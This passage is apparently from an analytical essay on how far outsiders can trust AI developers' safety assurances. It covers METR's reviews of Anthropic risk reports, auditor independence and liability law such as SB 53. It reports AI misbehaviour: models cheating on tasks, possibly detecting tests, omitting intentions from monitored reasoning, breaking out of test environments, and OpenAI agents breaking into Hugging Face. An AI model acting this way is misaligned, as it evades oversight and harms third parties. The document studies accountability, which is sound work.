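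| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | Report and a private supplement | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate | Veto and redaction; used neither |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August risk report | Internal version of the report only | Agreed, but questioned the methods | Veto and redaction; used neither |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated research, in the August risk report | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Agreed, but thought a warning threshold might already have been crossed | Redaction |

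### Mistakes that came out because someone asked

The first review covered a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that this risk was very low for Opus 4 and 4.1. METR also found the redactions reasonable, a judgment that readers of the public version could not have made themselves.

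METR had sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. Several concerned the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. Anthropic monitors this reasoning for signs of trouble, but a model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first replied that the amount of such pressure in training had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that it might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic had apparently not noticed the mistake, and without METR's question readers would have relied on it.

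In August 2026, preparing records for an outside reviewer also exposed a gap in Anthropic's search for break-ins by its models. The company had found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), its own staff were assembling transcripts for METR when they came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity.

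Both cases suggest that unreviewed documents contain the same kind of mistakes. They also show how much a reviewer still depends on the company. In 2025 METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. To check for misrepresentation, METR had permission to interview staff who had not seen the company's answers, but it managed to interview only one.

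### A sound conclusion with weak support

METR's objections grew as the models improved. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, again accepted that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But METR thought Opus 4.6 might recognise Anthropic's artificial test scenarios, and it knew of misbehaviour that those tests had not caught. When METR measured how long a task the models could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. METR's second major objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence of what the model could not do.

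For automated research, that evidence was mainly a survey. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company asked 16 of its staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. It reported that none believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) describes how the company reached that result.

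At first, three of the 16 thought such a replacement was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five, but not the other eleven, to clarify their answers. It explained that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. In its summary of the original review, METR (2026) called this a miscount. The accurate count was fifteen people who thought the model probably fell short and one who had not answered.

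The fifteen answers are also weaker evidence than they seem. The most reassuring option on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it impossible, yet Anthropic used the survey to support a rating of "very low". METR recommended adding an option below 1% or letting people write any percentage. It also doubted that staff could judge this accurately, because its earlier experiments had shown how badly developers estimate the effect of AI on their work.

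METR treated the follow-up messages and the wording of the survey as minor problems. The heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see", which might have nudged people towards a low answer. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five people, though it saw only summaries of those conversations.

The argument also had a gap that no survey could have filled. Anthropic reasoned that a model unable to fully automate research posed little risk of this kind. METR replied that AI could carry out every experiment while people still chose the direction, and that progress might then speed up dramatically without full automation.

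METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Private information from Anthropic helped, including examples of Opus 4.6's mistakes, but METR also needed supporting evidence from its own tests and from months of public use, which had produced no credible report of the model automating a field of research. If METR had relied only on Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

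A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A survey like Anthropic's would end in a reassuring result for 90% of safe models and 70% of dangerous ones, so a reassuring result lowers the reader's estimate only to about 8%. Months of public use would pass without an alarming report for 95% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones, so a quiet period then lowers the estimate to about 1.8%. The reader ends up agreeing with the developer, but public use alone would have lowered the estimate to 2.3%.

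The evidence from months of public use came too late for anyone who had to decide in February whether to rely on Anthropic's verdict. There will never be such evidence for a model that a company does not release, such as Anthropic's Model 2. It is also more useful for some risks than others. People would probably have noticed if a model had automated a whole field of research, but a few uneventful months are weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

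### What the veto changed

Anthropic could block publication of the March, May and 20 October 2026 reviews altogether. METR said in the spring that the process was still a pilot and that it wanted to move towards terms that allowed only redaction. Outsiders could not have seen a review that Anthropic blocked, so the published reviews don't show whether it blocked any.

Anthropic would have had difficulty vetoing a review secretly in the spring, because it let METR say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the reports. If no review had followed, people would have asked why. The power to veto might still have affected what METR wrote, because a reviewer can soften a sentence to avoid a dispute. For the October review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) stated in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic's feedback had changed none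 of their conclusions. That review was "relatively lightweight" and relied only on the internal version of the report. Mowshowitz (2026) summarized the review in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* as questioning the method while affirming that the risk was low.

Revisions before publication affect readers more often than vetoes do. An earlier draft of METR's 2025 review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had improved its report. The public got a better report but a less accurate idea of what Anthropic would have published without help. In March and May, METR solved this by publishing two reviews each time, one of the original document and one of the revised text. METR (2026) recommended that readers use the review of the original. In May, only that review lists the miscounted answer as a significant problem, because METR expected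 Anthropic to correct it.

METR also ran a joint pilot with AI companies under freer terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the companies had no right to approve the industry-wide publication. It calls this a meaningful improvement but warns that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

### Reviewers inside the company

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a METR team access like that of its own employees. It argued that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, and that evaluators with deep access could share reasoned conclusions instead. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) gives the terms. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and on its equipment, with access similar to that of its risk assessment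 teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can still require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

Three weeks later METR published two documents based on extensive internal data. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May METR had accepted what Anthropic wrote about the model's abilities and criticised only the reasons it gave, but now it had doubts about the abilities too. A reader who learned only that METR agreed about the risk would not have known about these doubts.

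The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence its reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it was unable to discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

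So METR now sees more of the evidence, but its readers, at least in this case, see much less of it. In March, METR judged that Anthropic's five redactions hid little that would have improved public understanding of the risk. Readers could follow most of the argument and disagree with METR about it. In November, they had to trust METR's reading of ambiguous data that they could not see. This may well be an improvement, since specialists with full access are likely to judge better than outsiders with partial information, but it makes METR's independence far more important.

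Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026) that METR is not independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges pointed out that such ties could disqualify an accountant from an audit. Gyges also thought that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had.

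The last point is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement with resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. But METR can only publish, and Anthropic can end its access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiner and can be ordered to change by the examiner's agency. The effect of the social ties is less certain. METR's criticism in May was blunt, which a captured reviewer might have avoided. However, METR has accepted the overall rating in all five reviews. The ratings may have been right, but outsiders have never seen what METR and Anthropic would do if METR concluded that the risk was high. METR has also not always claimed the role that others give it, writing in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not intended to claim "to have audited anything" or to provide meaningful oversight.

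### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also need employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

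The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

The two accounts could both be true, since a researcher could have shared something with METR that was useful to its work but forbidden by company policy. An outsider would need to see the policies and the messages to decide whether the dismissals were justified.

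Whoever is right, an OpenAI employee who knows of a problem, and is unsure which details the rules allow them to share, now has more reason to say nothing. If METR hears of no problems from staff, that is now weaker evidence that there are none. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing clear rules on what employees may tell an evaluator. The two organisations seem to have stayed in contact, or at least METR still published work on OpenAI's systems. On 22 October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit working on AI safety, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misaligned models and had found several new weaknesses.

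### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose their own auditors comes from outside AI. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a field experiment run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India. Certain industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the customer.

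The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. In the other half, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers later repeated the measurements at some of the plants, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, or fine airborne dust. Back-checks found that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants also reduced their emissions.

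Of 100 plants under the old system, 59 exceeded the limit. If the 7 that auditors reported really were among them, the other 52 received clean reports, as did the 41 plants that complied. A clean report then lowered the chance that a plant was over the limit only from 59% to 56%, and the likelihood ratio was roughly 1.1. If the 80% reduction applied equally to particulates, about 10 violators would get clean reports instead of 52, and a plant with a clean report would have about a 20% chance of being over the limit.

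The experiment shows that a technically competent outsider with site access can produce almost worthless reports if the incentives are bad enough. Because the researchers changed several things at once, it can't show how much each change contributed.

AI reviews currently resemble the old system in that Anthropic picked its reviewer, METR. Anthropic does say that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess or depend on it financially, which removes the most obvious pressure. Random assignment would be difficult while so few organisations can do the work, but back-checks would be easier to introduce. A second team could rerun a random sample of tests, or reread transcripts that the first team had classed as harmless. Back-checks would work less well for an overall judgement about risk, because two careful reviewers can disagree about it, whereas anyone with the right instrument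 can measure the concentration of dust in a chimney.

### Testing without permission

Testers can avoid most of these problems by not asking the developer first. In 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested chatbots covertly and published its own report. A developer cannot prepare a special version for a tester it doesn't know about, and it doesn't get a draft to review. An agency like GAO also doesn't depend on the company's goodwill for its next assignment.

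Covert testers use the product as an ordinary customer gets it, with its safeguards and surrounding software. This can be an advantage. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, warned that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it. But covert testers can't switch the safeguards off to see what the model could do without them, and they learn nothing about internal models or training.

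Outside reviewers are better placed to disprove an assurance than to confirm one, since a single harmful answer shows that a safeguard can fail but a run of refusals proves little. Private researchers who test safeguards this way also risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend safe harbours, which legally protect good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established good practice.

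### Levels of assurance and audit cards

Because reviews differ so much, Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | How auditors work | What an outsider can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They examine mainly a particular system and rely heavily on the company's information | The verdict on that system is reasonable if the company's information was right |
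| 2 | They see more non-public material, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company | The verdict has survived some checking of the company's own account |
| 3 | They take still fewer assumptions for granted, across the company's systems and processes | Error or concealment is less likely, but not excluded |
| 4 | They gather enough evidence to rule out significant deception | The company did not mislead the auditors about anything important |

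In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described level 1 as the peak of existing practice. They recommended it as a baseline for the most capable AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judged levels 3 and 4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. METR's work inside Anthropic appears to move towards level 2, because its staff can look things up instead of asking. Even so, nobody can yet offer outsiders a review that rules out deliberate deception by the developer, so anyone who takes "independently reviewed" to mean this is overestimating the review.

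Brundage and colleagues also want to protect auditors from the companies they assess. They call for standard terms to stop companies shopping around for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and working for AI companies, and a separate body to oversee the auditors. Audit findings should also lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, as METR's reviews illustrate. METR noted in its May review that its conclusions did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had described in an April risk update. METR's November verdict concerned models that were almost four months old.

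A reader can place a review on such a scale only if the reviewer explains how the review was done. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short standard statement to accompany each evaluation, covering who the auditors are, what they examined, their methods and access, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the results. Staufer and colleagues found that most existing evaluation reports left out important context, such as conflicts of interest and the type of access to the model.

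METR already publishes much about the terms of its tests, including who could redact its text and whether they did. System cards often give less detail about the outside tests they quote. If a developer writes only that an external organisation tested its model and found no serious problem, the testers may have had a month with the safeguards switched off or a few days with the public product. They may also have found something the developer chose not to quote. Until the developer or the testers publish the terms, a reader should assume the weaker kind of test.

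## What a false assurance costs the developer

An outside reviewer can expose a false assurance, but the prospect of exposure keeps a developer honest only if exposure is expensive. The economist Gary Becker worked out the reasoning for crime in general in the 1960s. For a developer, honesty pays when

p × L > G

Here p is the chance that someone catches the lie and penalizes the developer, L is what the developer loses as a result, and G is what it gains by lying. The earlier reputation calculation was a special case in which the developer could lose only its future credibility. Fines, damages and court orders add to L.

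### A fine of one million dollars

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) directly penalises false statements about catastrophic AI risk. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. Amendments reduced that maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

Suppose a developer knows that its new model has crossed a threshold. If it admits this, it must delay the release by a month to build safeguards. If a month of sales is worth $100 million in profit, the developer gains that much by lying. Even if the state were certain to catch the lie and impose the maximum fine of $1 million, the developer would come out $99 million ahead. The fine alone would deter only lies that brought the release forward by less than about seven hours, or about an hour and a half if the developer had a one-in-five chance of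 paying it.

The state could allege several violations, but it would need more than 100 for the penalties to exceed the developer's gain, or more than 500 if the developer had a one-in-five chance of paying. The law leaves open whether a sentence that appears in a system card, a blog post and an interview counts as one violation or three.

Other losses matter far more. The amounts in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how the condition works.

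| What the developer loses if exposed | Amount | Running total | Chance of exposure needed to deter the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine for one violation | $1 million | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| Damages to people harmed | $100 million | $101 million | 99% |
| Customers who leave | $250 million | $351 million | 28% |
| A two-month delay to the next model | $200 million | $551 million | 18% |

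With all four losses included, a developer that expects a 20% chance of exposure does slightly better by telling the truth. Removing the fine would hardly change the result.

The table probably overstates the deterrent, because only the extra loss caused by the lie should count. If a model helps someone carry out an attack, customers may leave and victims may sue even if the developer had warned everyone. If half of the $550 million in other losses would have occurred without the lie, the chance of exposure needed to deter it doubles to about 36%.

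Some false statements are also more likely to be exposed than others. If a developer falsely writes that it ran a certain test or monitored its models around the clock, the records will be missing and some employees will know the claim is untrue. A false statement that a risk is "very low" leaves much less evidence, because the fact that a rare disaster hasn't happened yet is compatible with almost any level of risk.

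### What SB 53 covers

SB 53, in force since January 2026, bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's most advanced models, or about how the developer manages that risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. An assurance that a chatbot gives sound medical advice would normally fall outside this ban.

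Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and make no materially false or misleading statement about whether they are following it. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the involvement of outside evaluators, which they can do in a system card. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller developers of such models, but the clause that sets the $1 million penalty applies only to the large ones.

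A developer's duty to follow its own framework can make its assurances more credible, because the state can compare the company's conduct with a written standard. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI disputes, relied on this duty. The duty also makes vague commitments, such as a promise to "consider" a pause, legally safer for the company. Developers may change their frameworks if they publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

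The ban doesn't apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. Because this exempts reasonable, honest mistakes, the threat of a penalty doesn't guarantee that a statement is true. The strict developer in the earlier example gave its assurance to 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. If half of those false assurances were lies and half were reasonable mistakes, a penalty that stopped every lie would reduce the 20% to 10% and raise the likelihood ratio from 4.5 to 9, but the mistakes would remain. The reasonableness requirement still helps, because a company that avoided testing so that it could sincerely write "we have no evidence of danger" might not qualify for the exception.

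Several parts of the law make a false assurance more likely to be exposed. A developer that redacts a document published under the law must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents may report serious dangers or violations to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues without retaliation. The list of permitted recipients doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so they help the attorney general catch a false assurance but don't help the public directly. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

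### New York, Europe and the older laws

Other rules cover more kinds of statement, and some carry much larger penalties.

| Rule | What can make a developer liable | Possible loss | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | False statements about catastrophic risk; breaking its own framework | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | False statements; failing to report as required | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
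| EU AI Act | Breaking the duties for general-purpose models; misleading the European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Deceiving consumers | Usually a binding order first, then fines for breaking it | In force; investigation under way |
| US securities law | Misleading investors | Investors' losses | In force |

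New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles SB 53. The governor signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment reduced the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The maximum is now $3 million, which under the assumptions above would deter only a lie worth less than a day of sales. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that the state's attorney general can sue over false statements but private citizens cannot.

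New York may be better than California at catching violations because it is setting up permanent offices to catch them. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. In November 2026 the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. It is too early to know how active either office will be.

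The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. A developer with annual revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, enough to matter in the calculation above. The act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. It also penalises developers for giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information when asked. A misleading sentence in a system card could become evidence that a developer had not carried out those duties, though it is not automatically a violation.

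The accompanying Code of Practice is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Under that chapter, a developer sends the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each covered model. The public may get only a summary. The largest potential fines therefore apply mostly to statements that outsiders don't see, though a developer would take a risk by telling the AI Office one thing and the public another.

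The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. But it usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, and in 2021 the Supreme Court removed its main way of recovering consumers' money in court. Its usual remedy is an order, often lasting 20 years, and each breach can cost the company more than $50,000. The requirement that a claim affect consumers' choices fits statements about privacy or account security better than statements about novel biological weapons, which few people consider when choosing a chatbot.

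Securities law matters more once a developer sells shares to the public. Buyers in an initial public offering can sue the company over a materially false or misleading statement in its prospectus without proving that it knew the statement was wrong. Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026, and this rule applies once the registration takes effect. For statements elsewhere, including system cards that investors read, they normally have to prove that the company intended to mislead them or was extremely reckless, and connect the statement to their own losses. These rules don't compensate people who are harmed by a model but own no shares.

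### The investigations and lawsuits of 2026

*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, on 14 October. The agency has not accused either company of a violation. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks for marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Curi's account, which *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises, relied on an unnamed source for the contents. Investigators could use the documents to compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October.

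In June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The ten counts include deceptive trade practices, fraudulent misrepresentation, negligence and public nuisance. The state alleges that the company concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). PPC Land (2026) reported that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation. Naming Altman personally could deter executives who might otherwise approve a false statement and leave shareholders to pay for it.

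On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia separately sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. They allege that the company misled people about ChatGPT's safety and did not adequately disclose known risks, such as reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging self-harm. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, as saying OpenAI is "lying to Iowans". OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect.

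These suits mainly concern everyday use, where a false assurance is much more likely to be exposed than one about weapons, because families can complain and conversations leave records. The amounts can also be large, since a similar consumer protection strategy won $942 million from Meta. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless the company can demonstrate that the models share human values. Such an order could cost a leading developer far more than any fine in the table.

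California's suit of 16 November, which followed the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, concerns statements closer to the assurances in system cards. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. It also alleges that these statements were misleading because OpenAI knew its safeguards were inadequate and did not follow its own internal policies.

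The state can challenge the statements under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It can also challenge the testing as a danger to the community under public nuisance law, even if every statement was accurate. The front page of the complaint cites these two laws and not SB 53, although a breach of another statute can also count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

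The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so 400 violations by one defendant would match SB 53's $1 million. Courts can count violations by how often a company repeated a misleading message. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. California is also asking for restitution, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and binding changes to OpenAI's practices.

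The investigation has already produced a figure that outsiders lacked. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, the public record covered at most about a third of them. The difference may partly reflect how each side defines an incident, and the state complains that OpenAI has refused to provide details of all the incidents.

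OpenAI disputes the state's portrayal. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. Those steps may help OpenAI when a court considers what the company should do next, but they are a weaker answer to the claim that its statements before July were misleading.

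The lawsuits against OpenAI suggest that giving a false assurance has become riskier for developers. A developer writing a system card in December 2026 knows that a state may later demand the internal messages behind it. The number of suits is a poor measure of how often OpenAI has lied, because attorneys general choose prominent targets, several are making similar allegations, and no court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

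### Wording that is hard to prove false

A developer can also reduce its legal risk by making less specific claims. American courts generally don't hold companies liable for puffery, which is praise so vague that no reasonable person would rely on it. A phrase like "industry-leading" is a typical candidate, but "We tested the model for 3,000 hours" is not, because someone could check it.

The health insurer Cigna benefited from this distinction. It had told investors it had policies and procedures for complying with Medicare rules, and its code of ethics stressed compliance and integrity. In 2016 regulators found serious failures and temporarily barred it from enrolling new Medicare customers. Investors sued, but in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019) a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal, finding the statements too generic for a reasonable investor to rely on. By the same reasoning, a developer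 that writes only that it takes safety seriously and has appropriate safeguards would be hard to sue even if those safeguards failed badly.

Opinions receive some protection too. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion in a company's registration statement is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. Such an opinion can still mislead investors if the company omits important facts about its basis. If a developer wrote in a prospectus that it believed a risk was low, but didn't disclose that it had run no relevant tests, the omission could make it liable because readers would reasonably assume the belief had some basis.

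US securities law also has a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, such as forecasts and plans. If a company identifies a statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, investors generally can't sue if it proves wrong. "We expect our safeguards to keep pace with our models" might qualify, but "this model does not reach the threshold" would not, because it describes the present. The statutory safe harbour excludes initial public offerings, so Anthropic can't use it for the forecasts in its prospectus. Courts may still consider the accompanying warnings when deciding whether the text was misleading.

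Warnings can mislead when they describe something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In March 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years. Its parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors that such problems could harm its business. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet told them that those risk factors had not materially changed. A newspaper revealed the flaw that October, and Alphabet's share price fell.

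In *In re Alphabet* (2021), a federal appeals court let the investors' case over the quarterly reports proceed, because a warning about what could happen may lead readers to think it hasn't happened yet. The court was deciding whether the allegations would be enough if true, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million, so no trial established the facts. The court also rejected claims based on Alphabet's broader statements about its commitment to privacy, because it considered those statements too vague.

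The decision is especially relevant to repeated assurances. Even as boilerplate, "no material change" can mislead if the company has learned something important since the last document. A developer takes a similar risk if it writes "our models could break out of a test environment" after some have already done so. This may be one reason Anthropic described its models' break-ins in its prospectus as things that had happened, and not only as possibilities.

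Liability can therefore make specific assurances both more believable and rarer. The developer in the first example stands to gain $100 million if readers fully believe it. If it lies in a specific sentence, it has a 20% chance of losing $551 million, an expected loss of $110 million. If an honest developer has a 2% chance of losing the same amount through a mistaken judgment against it, its expected loss is $11 million. Neither developer faces legal risk from a vague sentence, but both gain less from it if readers discount it.

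| Wording | Net gain for an honest developer | Net gain for a lying developer |
|---|---|---|
| Specific sentence | $89 million | A loss of $10 million |
| Vague sentence that readers discount heavily | $70 million | $70 million |
| Vague sentence that readers barely discount | $95 million | $95 million |

If readers give vague wording little weight, only the honest developer chooses the specific sentence, so readers can tell the honest developer from the lying one, much as employers use education to tell workers apart in Spence's example. If readers trust vague wording almost as much as specific wording, both developers choose the vague sentence, and the law has made system cards less informative. A good-faith exception like California's reduces this problem because it lowers the honest developer's risk. Readers can also reduce it by giving little weight to phrases like "appropriate safeguards".

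## Assurances that were later withdrawn or contradicted

Fines, lawsuits and lost customers can deter false assurances only if someone discovers that they were false. In four cases between April 2025 and August 2026, there is enough public evidence to compare what OpenAI or Anthropic said with what came out later. Nobody has proved that either company lied in any of these cases.

### OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.6

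On 9 July 2026, OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.6 card that the new models "do not reach our risk framework's highest level (Critical)" in cybersecurity. As evidence, it said that in testing its two larger models, Sol and Terra, had been "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets".

A model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. High, the level below, includes models that automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. The boundary between the two levels therefore depends heavily on how well defended a target is, but the definitions include no measure of that.

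OpenAI used an internal test called VulnLMP to rule out Critical. Sol received the source code of widely used software, including browsers, along with a lot of computing time and tools for following many leads at once. OpenAI treated a crash only as a lead and required separate proof that an attacker could exploit the flaw. Sol worked for days at a time, found credible flaws and in some cases gained partial control of a program, but it never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI attributed this to the model's poor judgement about which leads deserved more effort. OpenAI also applied the result to Terra and Luna because they were weaker on other tests.

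Outside testers also found clear limits, but not a wide safety margin. Irregular, a security company, tested Sol on 197 challenges that involved finding and exploiting new flaws in current products. Sol solved 19, but none of the nine hardest. If those nine were equally difficult, nine failures would rule out only a success rate above about 28%. The UK AI Security Institute found that Sol completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two for GPT-5.5. The institute concluded that Sol could attack small, weakly defended networks if someone gave it access and told it to attack.

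Within days of the release, OpenAI models under evaluation broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported on 21 July that Hugging Face had announced the intrusion a week earlier without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company's own monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and that the company connected this to the intrusion a day later and notified Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, however, OpenAI learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control.

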